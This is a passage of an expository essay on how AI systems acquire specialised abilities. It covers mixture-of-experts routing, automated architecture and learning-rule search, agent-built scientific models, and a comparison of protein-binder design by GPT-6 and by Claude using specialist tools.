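Here Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. The experts in language models often don't specialise by subject, such as law or chemistry. In 2024 Albert Jiang and colleagues at Mistral AI examined Mixtral, which has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. The router distributed biology abstracts, philosophy papers and physics papers among the experts in almost the same way. Its choices depended more on syntax. For example, it often sent the word "self" in Python programs to the same expert.

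Later that year, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found much clearer specialisation by subject in OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. Some experts handled a far larger share of scientific papers or program code than of ordinary text. Mixtral's experts may have started as copies of one network, which could have made them more alike.

Whether experts specialise also depends on the training goal. Developers penalise a router that overuses some experts, so that the others don't go unused. The penalty is roughly proportional to Σ fᵢpᵢ, where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. Suppose a router has four experts and sends all code to one, all law to another, all chemistry to a third and all poetry to the fourth. If developers calculate the penalty on a single Python file, the sum is 1, the worst possible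 value. If they calculate it on equal amounts of all four subjects, the sum is 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 0.25, the best possible value. In 2025 Zihan Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba reported that many developers had been calculating the penalty on small batches, which discouraged specialisation by subject. When they used much larger batches, the experts specialised more and the models performed better.

These patterns show where tokens go, but not whether the experts have skills that the rest of the network lacks. Zihan Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek came closer to testing this in 2024. For each of several tasks, they trained only the 5% to 15% of experts that the model used most for that task. This worked about as well as training the whole model, so a few experts could hold much of what the model needed to learn for a task. The experts specialise usefully, but they all have the same internal design and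 differ only in their learned weights.

### Searching for designs and learning rules

Architecture search changes the network's design. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one network to propose designs for others, trained each design and rewarded the first network for accurate ones. After 12,800 designs and with 800 graphics processors, the best had an error rate of 3.65% on a standard set of small images, slightly lower than a comparable human design. But Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found in 2019 that picking designs at random from a similar set of options worked about as well as several sophisticated searches. People had already limited the options to good components, so they deserved much of the credit for the results.

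In 2021, David So and colleagues at Google gave their search more freedom by letting it change the low-level operations in a transformer's code. Most of the improvement in the resulting design, Primer, came from two changes: squaring the output of a simple function in the feed-forward layers, and adding a small convolution that mixes each word's attention vectors with those of the words just before it. At 500 million parameters, Primer needed about a quarter of the training computation to match a standard transformer. The convolution relies on locality, one of the assumptions that people build into vision networks, and the search arrived at it automatically for text.

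By 2025 language models were proposing the designs. Yixiu Liu and colleagues described ASI-Arch, in which language-model agents suggested changes to linear attention, a cheaper variant of attention, then wrote the code, ran the tests and analysed the results. After 1,773 experiments, which used 20,000 processor-hours, they reported 106 designs that beat strong human ones. The best designs improved results by only about a percentage point on average, and the models tested had only a few hundred million parameters. Some of the apparent gain is also luck, because the best designs were selected from so many candidates. None of these designs has become standard in large models.

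A stronger result from the same year concerns a learning rule, the procedure that determines how a system changes after each experience. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind let a population of game-playing agents learn with a rule that was itself a neural network. This network took an agent's moves, rewards and predictions as input and produced targets for the agent to move towards. The researchers adjusted it so that the agents would earn more reward. They didn't specify what the agents' extra predictions should mean, and some came to spike just before a reward or another important event.

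The rule discovered using 57 Atari games outperformed all the established human-designed rules on those games, including MuZero's. It also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that were not used to discover it. Widening the range of games used for discovery improved the rule's performance on other unfamiliar tasks. This is the best evidence that a machine can find a better general method of learning than the ones people designed, at least for games. People still chose the overall form of the agents and the rule-network.

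DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues introduced in May 2025, searches for algorithms that a computer can score. Gemini language models generate changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than with Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. It also sped up one of the operations used in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

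AlphaEvolve's method is general, but most of what it finds is specific to one problem. The matrix procedure doesn't help with scheduling, for example. Primer's changes and the game-playing rule apply much more widely. None of these searches produced a new perceptual system for a subject, such as a codic cortex, and they mostly optimised scores that people had chosen. A search for better perception would need a score that detects it. Overall loss may not be enough, because a general network can lower its loss while hardly learning to see.

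### Agents that write models for a science

A language model can also build a specialised part the way an engineer does, by writing the code for it. In September 2025 Eser Aygün and colleagues at Google described a system that writes scientific software, tests it on real data and uses a tree search to decide which version to improve next. One task was to combine measurements of single cells from different laboratories, removing differences caused by equipment while preserving biological ones. The system found 40 methods that scored higher than the best human-made method on a public leaderboard. The top one, which combined two existing methods, beat that human-made method by 14%.

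The system wrote 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States more accurately than the official ensemble, which averages forecasts from many expert teams. In both cases, the agent made specialised models that could work without it afterwards. These discoveries depended on a reliable score, and the leaderboard measures only some of what biologists want.

Neural networks for biology are harder to build than statistical methods, but agents have made progress on them too. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. Reproducing a tool is easier than inventing one, because the design already exists and the target result is known. Still, an agent that can rebuild a specialist model can presumably also try many modifications to it.

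### GPT-6 designs proteins

In November 2026 OpenAI tested whether a general model could work without the specialised parts. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that GPT-6 models design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. The main laboratory test was to design minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein.

GPT-6.2 proposed three-dimensional shapes for five targets. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that a specialised network called SolubleMPNN then chose amino acids that should fold into those shapes, and two structure predictors, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, helped select the designs to make. OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. Every target had at least one success, but more than half of the successes were on IL-17A.

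Those experiments tested GPT-6.2's shapes, while other models wrote the sequences and selected the designs. A second set tested its sequences. GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for known structures, and 85% of its designs for one target bound to it, as did 62% for another. It also rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. These rates are much higher partly because starting from shapes already known to work makes the task easier.

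RFdiffusion, a well-known specialised diffusion model from 2023, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on MotifBench, a computer test in which a model must build a protein around a given fragment. A newer internal OpenAI model had a clear lead, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the test's requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. However, specialised models have improved since 2023.

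GPT-6.2 also did well at docking, which means predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein. According to Faisal, it scored 93% on the PoseBusters test, against 50% for the specialist DiffDock-L. OpenAI warns that some of the model's scores may partly reflect memorisation, because the test structures were public. That warning matters for docking, where even specialised systems have tended to recall how molecules bind.

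The models were much worse at the task AlphaFold was built for, predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. OpenAI's best internal model had an average TM-score of 0.38, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93. Scores below about 0.5 usually mean the overall fold is wrong. Even the smallest SimpleFold scored 0.61 on its harder set of proteins, although the test sets differ.

A model can design proteins even if it can't tell how most proteins fold, because a designer can choose a simple, regular shape, such as a bundle of helices, whereas a predictor has to deal with whatever evolution produced. In one example, GPT-6 first proposed how its protein might touch the target, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids. This is skilled design, but it relies on reasoning and computation. The model's low score for predicting structures suggests that it doesn't have a native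 sense of how a chain folds.

### Claude with a box of specialist tools

Three months earlier, Anthropic had tried the opposite arrangement, in which a general model ran specialised ones. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview researched each target, chose where a protein should attach to it, installed open-source design networks and ran them for one or two days. Claude then delivered 30 ranked designs per target, which two outside laboratories tested. Of 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. Among the designs Claude ranked first, 49% bound.

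Four of these targets were also in OpenAI's test:

| Target | GPT-6.2's shapes: designs that bound | Claude with specialist models: designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| VEGF-A | 8 | 54 of 90 |
| PD-L1 | 5 | at least 36 of 90 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 49 of 90 |
| TrkA | 1 | at least 14 of 90 |
| IL-17A | 18 | not tested |

If OpenAI divided its 322 designs evenly among the targets, about 7% of its designs for the four shared targets bound to them, compared with at least 42% of Claude's. The laboratories used different tests and standards, and OpenAI published no measurements of how tightly its proteins bind, but a sixfold difference is large enough to suggest that specialised generators gave Claude an advantage. Both teams used specialised networks to write sequences and filter candidates, so the main difference in method was how they generated the protein shapes, though Claude also used a lot of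 computation to improve its designs.

People contributed a good deal to Claude's results. Its instructions were about 16,000 words long, and a third of that was scientific guidance. They specified the tools, seven generators Claude had to use and how to score the designs. Brooks could fairly say that people had again built in their own knowledge, this time through the prompt. But nobody told Claude which part of a target to aim at. For eight of the ten targets with a known natural partner, Claude aimed at least 91% of its designs at the surface where that partner binds.

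Claude's designs also outperformed those from an open competition to bind a protein called RBX1. Of Claude's 90 designs, 28 succeeded, compared with 9 of the competition's 245 new designs. When the same laboratory measured Claude's best design alongside the competition's winner, Claude's bound more than ten times as tightly.

### Is a borrowed module a form of intuition?

Intuition in the sense used here excludes outside tools, so a model that calls ESMFold2 has no better intuition about proteins than a person who does the same. The knowledge is in ESMFold2's weights, and the caller receives only its output.

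Shanehsazzadeh's results illustrate this. Claude's rankings scored 0.48 on average precision, which measures how close to the top of a ranking the successful designs come. A random order scored about 0.35, but the structure predictors' confidence score, recalculated afterwards, reached 0.52. Claude's order mostly followed that kind of score, and whatever judgement it added did not improve the ranking.

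Claude also had no independent sense of when the predictors were wrong. None of its 90 designs for the bacterial protein MBP bound to it, and only three of 90 bound to BBF-14, a human-designed protein not found in nature. The predictors had scored these designs almost as highly as those for VEGF-A, 60% of which bound.

One could reply that the caller and the module together form one mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's memory if he always carries it and trusts its contents. The human brain is also made of parts, and the areas that produce speech don't contain the knowledge in the visual cortex. But the visual cortex sends other areas a rich, constant stream of signals and receives signals back, whereas the man can look up a museum's address in his notebook without getting any feel for the city.

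The amount of information that passes between the parts therefore matters. A system that calls a structure predictor can read its confidence score and predicted coordinates, but not its internal representation, such as AlphaFold 2's large table of residue pairs. A confidence score with two decimal places can take 101 values, which is less than seven bits. By contrast, a visual encoder joined to a language model passes on hundreds of long vectors, and developers can train the two together so that the encoder supplies information the language model can use. The encoder runs in the same pass as the rest of the network, so it is part of the model's intuition even though it began as a separate system.

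Yudkowsky anticipated this difference in 2002, when he imagined combining Kasparov with Deep Blue. In a loose combination, Kasparov would wonder how to get his queen to a certain square, and Deep Blue would search a million moves and give him the answer. In a closer one, Deep Blue's search would make each position seem strong or weak to him as soon as he saw it.

Distillation can combine a model and the module it calls even more closely by training the model to produce the module's answers itself, so that it no longer needs the module after training. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search, DeepMind's chess transformer learned from Stockfish, and SimpleFold learned partly from AlphaFold 2's predictions. A general model could in principle call a specialist millions of times and train on the answers, although today people usually decide when to retrain a model.

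Joint training means training a general model directly on the domain's data. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a small model for designing proteins. Its developers started from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o to use what that model already knew, according to OpenAI's explanation quoted in the forum thread *Accelerating life sciences research*, and then trained it further on protein data. They gave it extra information about each protein's evolution and function, and larger models trained on more data improved predictably. This shows that a language model can acquire specialised knowledge in its own weights, but not that one large model can do this for many sciences without losing some of its other abilities.

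Distillation also fails for some skills. In 2024 Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta trained a language model to immediately give the answers it had previously reached by writing out extra steps. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, its accuracy rose from 30% to 98%. On school arithmetic problems the training didn't help. The model still got about 7% right without written steps, compared with more than half with them. A long calculation may not fit into a single pass through the network, however good the teacher is. Predicting a protein's structure fits into a network of moderate depth, so it is a better candidate for distillation than proving a theorem.

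A distilled model also learns its teacher's mistakes. If Claude had been trained to imitate the structure predictors it used, it would probably have been as confident as they were about its designs for MBP. Correcting such mistakes takes measurements that are independent of both models. Failed designs are especially useful because databases of protein structures contain mostly molecules that do bind. Anthropic has published the results for all 1,320 designs, including the 966 that didn't bind.
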